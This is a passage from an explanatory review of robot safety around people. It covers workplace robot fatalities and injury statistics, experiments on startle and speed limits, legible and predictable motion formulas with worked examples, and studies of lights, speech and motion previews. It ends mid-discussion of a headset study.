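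A machine can also be ready to move because it is set to respond to its own operator. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, describe a worker who wore the controller for a remote-controlled demolition robot at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the controller against the robot. The robot was not in emergency stop mode, so it moved and pinned him against a wall.

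### Where the robot moves, and when

Even someone who knows that a robot is running can be wrong about which parts of it move. On July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting company in Michigan entered the working area of a running robot. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. The rear of the robot pinned the operator against a steel post, stalled, and kept pressing against his chest. A colleague at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The operator died five days later.

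People often assume a robot's rear end is outside the danger zone, according to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, the CDC's account of the same death. Neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to have recognized that the robot could trap someone against the post, a safety measure meant to restrict unwanted movement of the arm.

The operator had 15 years of experience in die casting and had finished a one-week course on the robot three weeks earlier. He was warned during the course not to enter the robot's work area while it was running, and colleagues who had seen him do so had warned him too. CDC suggests that he was overconfident. Each earlier visit without an accident would have seemed to confirm a mental model that left out the rear of the robot. But nobody knows why he went in that day. He had an air gun, so he may have been cleaning scrap metal off the floor. The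 safety rail had gaps 81 cm and 48 cm wide, which the company later closed with a fence. Such a fence would probably have kept him out whatever he believed.

NIOSH recommended that training courses emphasize that a stopped robot may start again and that a robot repeating one motion may switch to another. The second warning is relevant to a death on March 29, 2018, although the robots in that case may have done nothing new. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes the death and cites an OSHA record. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them to check that the problem was gone. The employee watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third, the employee entered one robot's area. The robot came down on the employee's head and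 pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

This employee had asked for the restart and watched the robots run, and so probably knew they were on. The employee may have believed that this robot had finished its part of the cycle, or that there was enough time to step in and out. Watching two cycles is enough to learn the order of a robot's movements, but not to learn much about how the pauses vary. The OSHA summary does not mention any change in the robots' movements on the third cycle or explain why the employee went in.

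### Whose turn it is

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes video of the robot taking one of the boy's pieces, then grabbing his finger as he tried to make a move. Four adults rushed in to free him. The Washington Times (2022) adds that he had quickly moved a piece onto the square the robot had just cleared, and that the robot caught his finger while reaching for that piece. Freeing him took about 15 seconds.

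A human player usually captures a piece in one smooth action. A robot arm may need two, one to lift the captured piece off the board and another to put its own piece on the square. The boy may have mistaken the first action for the whole move and thought it was his turn. The robot's program relied on the opponent to keep his hand away until the arm had finished. When he reached in sooner, neither the program nor the gripper protected him.

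The president of the Moscow Chess Federation blamed the boy for hurrying. ACS's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent* reports his claim that the organizers had told the children to wait until the robot finished its moves. If so, the boy knew the rule but did not follow it in the middle of a game. The federation had rented the robot, so it had an interest in this version of events, but its president also admitted that the operators would have to think about better protection. A vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, by contrast, called the robot "absolutely safe" and the injury a coincidence, according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*. AP reported that the same robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident, but this shows only that earlier opponents had waited or been lucky.

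### The wrong program

The best record of what people expected comes from a near-miss at a dance workshop in Britain on February 6, 2024, because everyone involved could discuss it afterwards. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional dancers, some of them with disabilities, improvised with two robot arms. The team could record one arm's movements and replay them on either arm. The arms looked identical, but one stood in a tight space surrounded by raised seating, and the other had more room to move, especially downwards. The team mistakenly replayed a recording from one arm on the other.

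A dancer was leaning back on cushions with her prostheses off, watching what she took for a routine test. The researchers later reviewed the video second by second. At 12 seconds, the person with the emergency stop button was watching the end of the robot's arm move lower. At 20 seconds, the dancer drew her arms in and glanced at the button operator, and the person at the software console stood up. At 27 seconds, the robot's arm changed direction and moved quickly toward the dancer's legs. The button operator pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the arm was close to her left thigh.

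The arm followed its recording correctly, but at first everyone in the room expected a different recording. Their shared mental model gave no protection until they noticed that the movement did not fit it. For about nine seconds they showed their unease in glances, posture and noises, but nobody spoke. The dancer later explained that she had not been ready in the way she would be in a performance: "Now the robot's doing something that no one's predicting."

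Earlier in the same workshop, a dancer deliberately turned their back on a moving arm, which briefly touched them. The dancer felt the contact and ducked. The button operator was uneasy but did not press the button because the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose. The movement that led to an emergency stop involved no contact, but the dancer in its way was unprepared and had little room to escape. The cushions the team had added for safety may have made escape harder.

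### What the injury records can show

Individual cases show that mistaken expectations can contribute to injuries, but not how often they do. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the official US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case description and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Maintenance was under way in at least 24. The descriptions named the maintenance task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 the task was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

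People doing these jobs approach a robot because it has stopped or is behaving strangely, so the figures fit the pattern of someone assuming that a still robot is switched off. They also fit other explanations, such as that a technician who knows the robot has power may go in anyway because shutting it down would take too long. The deaths were spread fairly evenly over the 26 years. Layne regards 41 as a probable undercount because his search could find only cases whose descriptions contained the right words. More recent records show that the deaths have continued. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal. One of those deaths was from natural causes, and the keyword alone does not prove that a robot caused the others.

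Records of nonfatal injuries are more numerous but often vaguer. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in employers' severe injury reports to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers looked for the tasks and mechanisms behind the accidents and concluded that the reports needed more structured and detailed descriptions.

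The largest set comes from Ohio's public insurance system for injured workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 2,399 claims by keyword search, had three reviewers read each one, and kept 1,076. About 85% of these involved seven days or fewer off work. The reviewers classified 815 claims, or 75.7%, as "collaborative", 34 as autonomous or automatic, and 227 as undetermined.

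Three-quarters of the robot injuries were classed as "collaborative" based on the task the person was doing. Two reviewers read a description of one to three sentences and decided whether the person was using the robot in an application such as assembly, material handling, inspection or welding, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The claims begin in 2001, years before arms designed for close contact became common, and in 590 cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. The figure therefore shows that most of the injured people were working with a robot in some way, but not that arms designed for shared workspaces caused most of the injuries or are more dangerous than others.

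Many of the Ohio claims have nothing to do with mistaken expectations about a robot's movement. About a fifth came from overexertion, which includes lifting robot parts, and another tenth from falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims the robot had no power. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 623 claims, or 57.9%, and a mistaken expectation could have played a part in some of these. In one claim the researchers describe, a man was reaching under an automated vehicle for a safety switch when a wheel moved and ran over his hand. He may have thought the vehicle would stay still, but the researchers do not report what he thought.

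Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. New safety standards and better technology may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and they did not know how many people worked near robots. The fall could also reflect fewer workers at risk or fewer people filing claims.

None of these studies estimates how many injuries began with a false belief. The descriptions were written to settle insurance claims or classify deaths, and a dead worker cannot explain what he expected. Schoonover and colleagues note that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot incidents happen. Even in a full investigation, investigators usually infer the victim's belief from where he was standing. Near-misses can provide better evidence of what people expected, as the dance workshop shows, but people have to report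 them, and someone has to ask what they expected before hindsight changes their answer.

### Measuring startle beside a robot

None of these records include workers who were startled but not injured. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) tested how often a robot's approach startles people. Their experiment had 29 participants (21 men and 8 women, average age 34). Each sat facing a robot arm and answered a quiz on a tablet, which kept them about as busy as assembly work might. They knew the robot was moving, but not when it would approach.

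The arm first traced a random number of squares 44 cm from the tablet. It then moved straight toward the person and stopped at one of six distances from the tablet's edge, from 25 cm to zero in steps of 5 cm. The order of the distances was random. At the closest stop, the robot was about 4 cm from the person's fingertips. In one set of approaches, the arm moved at 0.25 m/s for every distance. In the other, it moved at the highest speed it could reach over the distance it had to travel, between 0.55 and 1 m/s, so the approaches that ended closest to the person were also the fastest.

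After six approaches, the participants received hands-on training in groups of three and programmed the arm to pick up and place objects. Each then took another quiz while the robot repeated its approaches. In a companion study, *Involuntary motion in human-robot interaction*, the same research group examined how interactive user training affects startle and surprise. For safety, training differs from a speed limit because it changes the person's expectations rather than the robot's behavior. The main experiment grouped its results only by distance and speed, so it does not show how much of any change was due to training.

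Two people independently coded videos of the participants' faces and upper bodies for signs of startle, such as rapid blinking, a jerk of the shoulders or a sudden freeze, and signs of surprise, such as raised eyebrows or widened eyes. One coder had a background in sociology and did not know the purpose of the study when he began. The other was an engineer who had helped to set it up. They counted a sign only if it was connected with the robot's movement, for example because the person looked at the arm or stopped working. The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.805 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

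The first approach caused significantly more reactions than later ones. The researchers concluded that people had not expected it at all, so they excluded it and calculated how often people reacted to the remaining approaches at each tested combination of distance and speed. They arranged these rates in a *risk matrix* and drew a straight line through it to show the highest speed at each distance that should keep reactions below their chosen threshold of 15%.

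### A speed limit based on expectations

The Expectable Motion Unit is a part of the robot's control program that applies this limit. In the trial that followed, the speeds fit the formula

*v* = 0.03 + 1.5*d*

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* is the distance in metres. At 15 cm, for example, the limit is 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.255 m/s.

The robot also has a speed limit based on injury data. Within 30 cm of the person, it uses the lowest of three speeds: the one the task calls for, the injury limit and the expectation limit. Beyond 30 cm, the expectation limit doesn't apply. Suppose the task calls for 0.60 m/s and the injury limit is 0.40 m/s. At 15 cm, the expectation limit is 0.255 m/s, so the robot moves at that speed. At 25 cm, the expectation limit rises to 0.405 m/s. The injury limit is now the lowest of the three, so the robot moves at 0.40 m/s.

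The injury limit makes a blow from the robot's arm weaker, while the expectation limit is meant to reduce the chance that a startled person jerks a hand into the arm's path.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the limit on 11 new people, using the same procedure. The two coders recorded how often they reacted:

| Distance | Robot speed | Reactions, first coder | Reactions, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
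| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

The researchers report that the robot met the 15% threshold in five of the six approaches, but they include the approach to 5 cm, where only the second coder's figure is below the threshold. The robot met it in four approaches by the first coder's figures. The coders also agreed less than before, with a kappa of 0.65, perhaps because the reactions were weaker and harder to identify.

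At the closest distance, people reacted in 25% to 50% of approaches even though the robot was moving at only 0.03 m/s. Slowing it further would hardly help, so the remedy there may be to keep the arm farther away or to warn the person. The reactions are less surprising given that the researchers extrapolated the speed limits for the three closest distances, which are all below 0.25 m/s, the slowest speed in the first experiment.

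The sample is also small. A single reaction changed the reaction rate by about five percentage points, which implies about 20 approaches at each distance. One reaction in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 25%, so even the good results at 15 cm and beyond do not establish that the rate is under 15%. The trial had no comparison group that the robot approached at full speed, so it is hard to tell how much the speed limit lowered the rate.

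The percentages probably overstate how often people made a dangerous movement, because raised eyebrows counted as a reaction just as a jerk of the shoulders did, and raising the eyebrows cannot move a hand into the robot's path. On the other hand, the percentages leave out the first approach, which people expected least, and in a factory the robot movement nobody expects may be the one most likely to hurt someone. We can infer little about that case from a 15% limit that applies only to people who already know the robot may approach them.

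Kirschner and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against generalizing from one arm, one table and one kind of task. Other robots and jobs would need their own risk matrices, and the threshold might have to change with the person's condition, for example to be lower for someone sleepy and higher for someone watching the robot closely. The researchers suggest using eye tracking to measure the person's awareness. A repeat of the experiment that counted only movements of the hands, head and trunk, and reported the first approach separately, would give a better estimate of the danger.

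## Robot motion that people can predict and read

Limiting a robot's speed near people makes its approach less startling, but it does not help them know where the arm is going. A worker at the bench may already know that the arm is about to fetch a gear from the left bin, or she may have to work this out from how the arm starts to move. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish these cases in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

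### The formulas

Both definitions assume that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. Engineers measure inefficiency as a cost *C*(*ξ*), where *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is a path. An observer who knows the goal *G* expects cheap paths more than expensive ones:

*P*(*ξ* | *G*) ∝ exp(−*C*(*ξ*))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the most predictable path is the cheapest one that reaches the goal.

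An observer who does not know the goal sees only a partial path *ξ*, from the start *S* to the hand's current position *Q*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she should assign to each possible goal:

*P*(*G* | *ξ*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*(*ξ*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, for the goal that the robot is really heading for:

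legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*ₐ | *ξ* up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P*(*G*) | How likely the observer thought goal *G* was before the robot moved |
| *C*(*ξ*) | The cost of the path so far |
| *V*(*Q*, *G*) | The lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G* |
| *V*(*S*, *G*) | The lowest possible cost of getting from the start to *G* |
| *Z* | The number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1 |
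| *G*ₐ | The robot's actual goal |
| *f*(*t*) | A weight that is larger early in the movement, such as *T* − *t* for a movement that lasts *T* seconds |

The fraction with the exponentials compares the most efficient route to *G* through *Q* with the most efficient route to *G* overall. If *Q* is a detour on the way to *G*, then *G* becomes less likely to be the goal. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early in the motion because any path makes its goal obvious by the end.

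### A reach toward two bins

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and two bins stand at (−0.2, 1) and (0.2, 1), in metres. Each metre of path adds 10 to the cost, and the worker at first thinks both bins are equally likely targets. The bins are equally far from the start, and the path so far has the same cost whichever bin the arm is heading for, so these terms cancel, leaving only the distances from the hand's current position to the bins.

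Halfway along the straight path to the left bin, at (−0.1, 0.5), the hand is 0.510 m from the left bin and 0.583 m from the right one. The worker's probability for the left bin is therefore

exp(−5.10) / (exp(−5.10) + exp(−5.83)) ≈ 0.68

If the hand instead swings out through (−0.25, 0.5), the distances are 0.502 m and 0.673 m, and the probability rises to about 0.85. The exaggerated path is 1.062 m long, 4% longer than the straight path of 1.020 m. The extra length adds 0.42 to the cost, so to someone who knows the goal, the exaggerated path is exp(−0.42) ≈ 0.66 times as likely as the straight one.

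The table shows the probability of the left bin at several points, if the hand advances toward the bins at a steady rate.

| Distance advanced | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 m | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 m | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 m | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Legibility score, with *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t* | 0.62 | 0.70 |

On the exaggerated path, the worker reaches 0.85 a quarter of the movement earlier. If the movement takes two seconds, she gains half a second, which is enough to see which bin is free or to take her hand out of the left one.

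A worker who already knows that the arm is going left gains nothing from a path exaggerated to make the goal clearer. Halfway through the reach, that path puts the arm 15 cm to the left of where she expects it, so it will reach her hand if she has rested it there. Most workers know the goal after a few identical cycles, so the straight path is usually better for repetitive work.

More exaggeration does not always make the goal clearer. According to the formula, a path through (−0.6, 0.5) would raise the halfway probability to 0.95, but that path is 39% longer and only about 0.02 times as likely as the straight path to be the expected motion. A real observer would probably start to wonder whether the arm was heading somewhere else, which the formula cannot capture because it includes only two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the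 path could depart from the expected one. In their tests with novices, exaggeration within that limit made motion significantly more legible, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident about the robot's goal.

### Experiments with robot arms

In the 2013 study, people watched recorded reaching movements, guessed the goal from the first part of each, and rated their confidence. The results supported the prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. The study measured how well people infer a goal from video when they have no other task and are in no danger of being hit.

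Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested 18 people working beside a real robot in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). The robot fetched colored cups for tea orders, and each participant collected the ingredients that matched the cup. Participants worked with three kinds of motion, which all took the same amount of time. Predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion was exaggerated. "Functional" motion only reached the cup without a collision, and the researchers deliberately picked some of its least legible paths. The main test was the third order, when the cups were close together and far from the robot.

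Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The total time for the order did not differ significantly, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess. Legible motion had no advantage on the first order, where the cups were well apart and the efficient path already made the right cup clear.

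The participants felt equally safe with predictable and legible motion. The researchers noted, though only informally, that a few leaned away protectively from the functional motion. Most people kept working while the arm moved erratically, and complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it felt dangerous. The researchers suspected that the laboratory setting had made participants trust the robot too much.

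The study also casts doubt on questionnaires about predictability. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. In an online follow-up, 16 other people imagined how the robot would move before watching both motions. In about 70% of their choices, they picked the efficient motion as closer to what they had imagined. People who have just worked easily with a robot seem to conclude that they had expected its movements, so researchers who want to learn what a worker expects need to ask before the robot moves.

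*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways for a robot arm to avoid a person. Each of the 111 participants experienced all four, in which the arm either sped up or slowed down as it moved aside and kept either a short or a long distance. Neither factor significantly affected their workload. Participants judged the arm more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down, while distance had little effect on their impressions.

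The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't justify speeding up near people. A faster arm carries more energy into a collision and may startle more people. But the result reveals a problem with safeguards that slow the robot, because a worker who thinks a slowing arm is undecided may reach in front of it when it is about to continue.

Legible motion can also reveal what a robot has inferred about a person. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) concerns robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. The controller estimates which object the user wants and helps move the arm toward it. If a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell which one the controller has chosen. She may keep steering when she could let go, or she may notice an error late.

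Their controller scores each small movement by how much more typical it is of someone heading for the inferred object than for the most easily confused alternative. It balances this score against progress toward the object. Because it scores one step at a time, it can respond immediately to the joystick. In an earlier journal article, Dragan and Srinivasa had named generating such motion during operation, in complex situations, as a remaining challenge. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the controller's estimate better and made less effort. Detecting a wrong estimate earlier might prevent an unwanted contact, but the reported gains were in understanding and effort.

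### Passing a robot in a hallway

People sometimes need to predict a robot's path rather than its goal. In a hallway, for example, anyone can see which end a robot is heading for, but not whether it will pass on the left or the right. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth past a mobile robot that used five methods in turn. They measured how long before the closest approach the person and robot settled on courses that would keep their centers at least 0.8 m apart.

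| What the robot did | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Signaled a side and changed it to suit the person | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Signaled a side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Avoided collisions without signaling | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Signaled which end of the hallway it was heading for | 0.08 s | 9% |

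The goal-based method met the 2013 definition of legibility, yet it was no better than no signaling. People also changed speed more abruptly with these two methods than with the three that signaled a side. A designer therefore has to choose what the motion reveals, and the useful fact is the one that determines where the person can safely go.

This is closer to a test of safety than the arm experiments because it measures expected separation. But 0.8 m is a threshold for comfort, and Goyal and colleagues chose the measure in an exploratory analysis after the experiment. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between methods. The robot also did more of the avoiding when it signaled a side, which may explain some of the benefit. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity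 Human-Robot Collaboration*, likewise found that a robot that adapted its motion to people improved fluency and worker satisfaction.

The formulas assume an attentive observer, but many workers have other things to look at. Goyal and colleagues model inattention by dividing the cost by a number *λ*, which makes the observer's estimates less certain. With *λ* = 2 in the two-bin example, the halfway probability drops from 0.68 to 0.59 on the straight path and from 0.85 to 0.70 on the exaggerated one. They also tested 45 new people who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. Legible motion still helped them move smoothly, but it did not consistently improve their ratings of the robot.

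### Several observers and changes of plan

In the two-bin example, the worker can see the hand move sideways. A colleague looking along the line of the bins from one side sees one bin behind the other. From there, the hand moves toward or away from her, which is hard to judge. In the extreme case, she gives each bin a probability of 0.5 whichever path the arm takes. Some planners, including two that Goyal and colleagues review, account for visibility and keep the expressive part of a movement within the person's field of view.

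With both people present, a planner that maximizes the average probability would still choose the exaggerated path, because the average at the halfway point rises from 0.59 to 0.67 even though the colleague learns nothing. Raising the lowest probability makes more sense for safety, since the person who knows least is the most likely to put a hand in the wrong place. No sideways exaggeration can help the colleague here, but setting one bin higher than the other would, and so would a light on the bin that the arm is about to use. If the colleague already knows the goal and the worker doesn't, the exaggeration helps the worker but makes the arm less predictable for the colleague.

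Legible motion can become a hazard when the plan changes. Suppose the hand has followed the exaggerated path to (−0.25, 0.5) when a sensor reports that the left bin is empty, and the controller redirects the hand to the right bin. The worker is fairly sure that the arm is going left, so she may be reaching into the right bin. The formula predicts that she will think the left bin more likely until the hand crosses the midline, 30 cm from the right bin. At 0.5 m/s, the hand then arrives in 0.6 seconds. If the hand had been redirected halfway along the straight path, it would have crossed the midline 39 cm from the right bin. A real observer would probably notice the sharp turn sooner than the formula predicts, but legible motion encourages her to commit early, which leaves her worse off if the plan changes.

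In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) list abrupt replanning, jitter and implausible recovery movements among the ways a robot can violate people's expectations even when its goal is clear. They recommend keeping replanning and recovery recognizable, and having the robot yield or ask for clarification when its motion cannot resolve the ambiguity. At the bench, the arm could stop and draw back before heading for the other bin.

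They also warn that a safety filter that acts only at the boundary of what is safe may intervene abruptly. Such a filter can prevent a collision and still surprise the person beside the robot.

### Estimating what people expect

The calculations so far depend on a cost function that the robot and the observer share. In practice, nobody knows the worker's cost function. She may expect an arm to keep low, to avoid passing over her hands, or to move as the last robot did. Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating her expectations from data instead. Their measure of predictability is

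*M* = (1/*N*) log *p*(*ξ* | *G*ₐ, *s*)

Here *ξ* is the completed movement, divided into *N* steps; *s* is the context (the task and its surroundings); and *p* is a model of how likely people think that movement is. A higher *M* means the movement is closer to what they expect.

To build the model, researchers ask people to demonstrate or approve movements for a known goal in a given context, then fit a probability distribution to those examples. One fitting method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the cost function from the demonstrations instead of having a programmer specify it. It chooses the function that best explains the demonstrations, assuming as before that a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

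Full demonstrations can be expensive, and a person's arm does not bend like a robot's. The researchers therefore add evidence from the robot at work. Whenever someone stops or corrects the robot, that movement counts against the model's estimate, and the corrected version counts as a new example. The adjusted probability is

*p*₂(*ξ*) ∝ *p*₁(*ξ*) × *q*(*ξ*)

where *p*₁ comes from the demonstrations and *q* is the probability that nobody intervenes. Suppose the demonstrations make two paths equally likely, but people interrupt one of them 40% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The weights are then 0.60 and 0.95, so the probabilities change from 50% each to about 39% and 61%.

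However, the data may not measure what people expect. People may demonstrate the movement they want rather than the one they expect, and may stop a robot because it is too slow rather than because it surprised them. A worker looking down at her bolts may not intervene, and the model would then count a movement she never saw as evidence of predictability. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies. They recommend checking the estimates in new conditions against how accurately people anticipate the robot, how often it surprises them and how often they intervene. Their paper is a proposal with no experiment.

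An average can also hide the most dangerous moment. Suppose each of 200 steps has a log-likelihood of −1, except for one sudden lunge at −21. The average is −1.1, the same as for a movement that is slightly unusual throughout. The proposal also calls for reporting rare and extreme behavior, because one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. The lowest log-likelihood of any step would be simple to add.

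### Predictable motion from learned policies

A learned policy is a robot controller trained from data rather than programmed with rules for its movements. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, used a Unitree G1 humanoid to test part of the idea that training on human demonstrations automatically makes such a robot predictable. An operator guided the robot's arm 99 times to a target 2 cm wide, from distances of 20 to 50 cm, and a neural network learned to reproduce the movements.

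The researchers compared the timing with Fitts' law, under which the time people need to reach a target grows with log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. People are used to this pattern in each other's movements. The law accounted for 74% of the variation in the operator's times and 60% in a simulation of the trained policy, but it did not hold on the real robot. Both in simulation and on the robot, the arm often reached the target area and then circled instead of stopping. The researchers suggest this happened because the training penalized large errors heavily but gave the network little guidance close to the target.

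A worker beside such an arm could not tell when it had finished. But the experiment used only one robot and one operator, and no observers tried to predict the movements. The robot also ran without feedback from its joint sensors, so gravity and imperfect motor control may have caused much of the failure.

Other researchers steer a policy after training it. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) starts with a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. The researchers left the trained policy unchanged and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of 200 simulated demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before each movement, the program chooses the legible style if another object lies inside an ellipse around the route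 to the target, and the efficient style otherwise.

In simulated reaches with another object close to the route, the steered arm's score for staying clear of that object rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while its efficiency score fell from 0.67 to 0.43. When the target was obvious, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. The arm reached its target more than 98% of the time. The method also ran on a real arm, but generating a movement took about five seconds on average, which is too long to respond to a hand that has just entered the workspace. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related method, tested on simulated reaching tasks, that can set a motion's legibility anywhere from ambiguous to clear.

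Engineers can therefore steer a learned policy toward paths that score well on a formula. Neither project tested whether people find those paths easier to read or predict. In the work by Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, "predictable" means efficient, and the demonstrations were computer-generated curves, so the policy learned nothing about what people expect. The switch also depends only on where the objects are, so the program exaggerates the arm's motion whenever the bins are close together, even if the worker already knows which bin the arm is heading for.

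Training a policy on human expectations from the start would be more direct. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest adjusting the training reward to favor predictable motion when the person's movements are uncertain, and speed when they are more certain and there is more room. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, note that developers train most large robot models for task performance, not for how people perceive their behavior. They consider it an open question whether such models can learn legible or predictable motion, or be steered toward it while they run. A policy that passed a predictability test would need retesting after retraining, because its movements could change while the worker's expectations stayed the same.

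## Signals and explanations that correct a person's expectations

A robot's motion can show which bin it is heading for, but a worker cannot tell by looking whether a still arm is off or waiting for a part. When the arm does move, she may not understand why. Designers can use signals, such as a lamp or a projected path, or explanations to correct a particular belief before she acts on it.

### Lights, sounds and speech

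Every kind of signal has practical drawbacks, and Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022) list several in *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Lights can be counterintuitive, and speech does not suit noisy factories. A screen draws the worker's eyes away from the job, and a tablet occupies her hands. A projector can draw a safety boundary on the bench, but it needs complex calibration and shows only two dimensions. Glare can also wash out a lamp or a projected line.

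*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested which signals people understand without training. The mobile robot had a strip of LEDs around its base. In half the conditions it used only these lights, and in the other half a small humanoid robot mounted on top spoke, gestured and turned its head. The researchers showed videos of the robot to 97 people online and demonstrated it live to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich. After each message, people chose its meaning from six options. The table gives the share who chose correctly, with both groups combined.

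| Message | Lights | Correct | Humanoid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | White, flashing twice a second | 39% | Waves and asks for assistance | 85% |
| Left turn | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | 33% | Looks left, points left and announces the turn | 77% |
| Error | Red, pulsing once a second | 77% | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and announces an error | 91% |

People recognized the red light fairly well, probably because red means a fault on many other devices. The yellow sweep imitated a car's turn signal, but two-thirds of people did not recognize it on a robot. That failure is more worrying because only the turn signal showed where the robot would go next.

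The robot also signaled that its path was blocked. The lights pulsed red, exactly as they did for an error, and 77% of people took the signal to mean an error. The humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked someone to clear it. With speech, 54% of people chose "error", compared with 28% without speech. The humanoid's lower figures do not necessarily mean that people misunderstood, because "the path is blocked" was not among the options, and a robot that asks for help is also trying to get attention. The more serious problem with the red light is that it looks the same on a robot that has failed and on one that will drive on as soon as someone moves the obstacle. The driverless forklift in Washington State was ready to drive on when it killed the man who pulled out the plastic wrap.

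Recognition was much worse in person. The average score was 65% online and 35% in the museum, where random guessing would give about 17%. The scores for the lights fell the most. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and viewing angles caused the drop, but they did not vary these separately. The messages were also easier to notice in the museum than they would be in a factory. The visitors had nothing to do but watch, and a sound marked the start and end of each message, while a worker looking down at a bolt would get no such cue.

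A factory can teach its staff what a yellow light means, so these figures matter most for visitors, new employees and temporary workers. They also suggest that a robot should not rely on speech alone near loud machines. The humanoid combined speech, gestures and head movements, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the results in the table. In the blocked-path test, though, people found the message harder to interpret when the humanoid was silent.

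### Motion previews and divided attention

A headset can show a worker where a robot's arm will go before it moves. Macciò and colleagues had 12 people assemble a wooden chair with Baxter, a two-armed robot that fetched the pieces and handed over tools. Each person did the job once with a headset and once without, and the order alternated from one person to the next. In the headset, a hologram of the robot made each movement three seconds before the real robot did.

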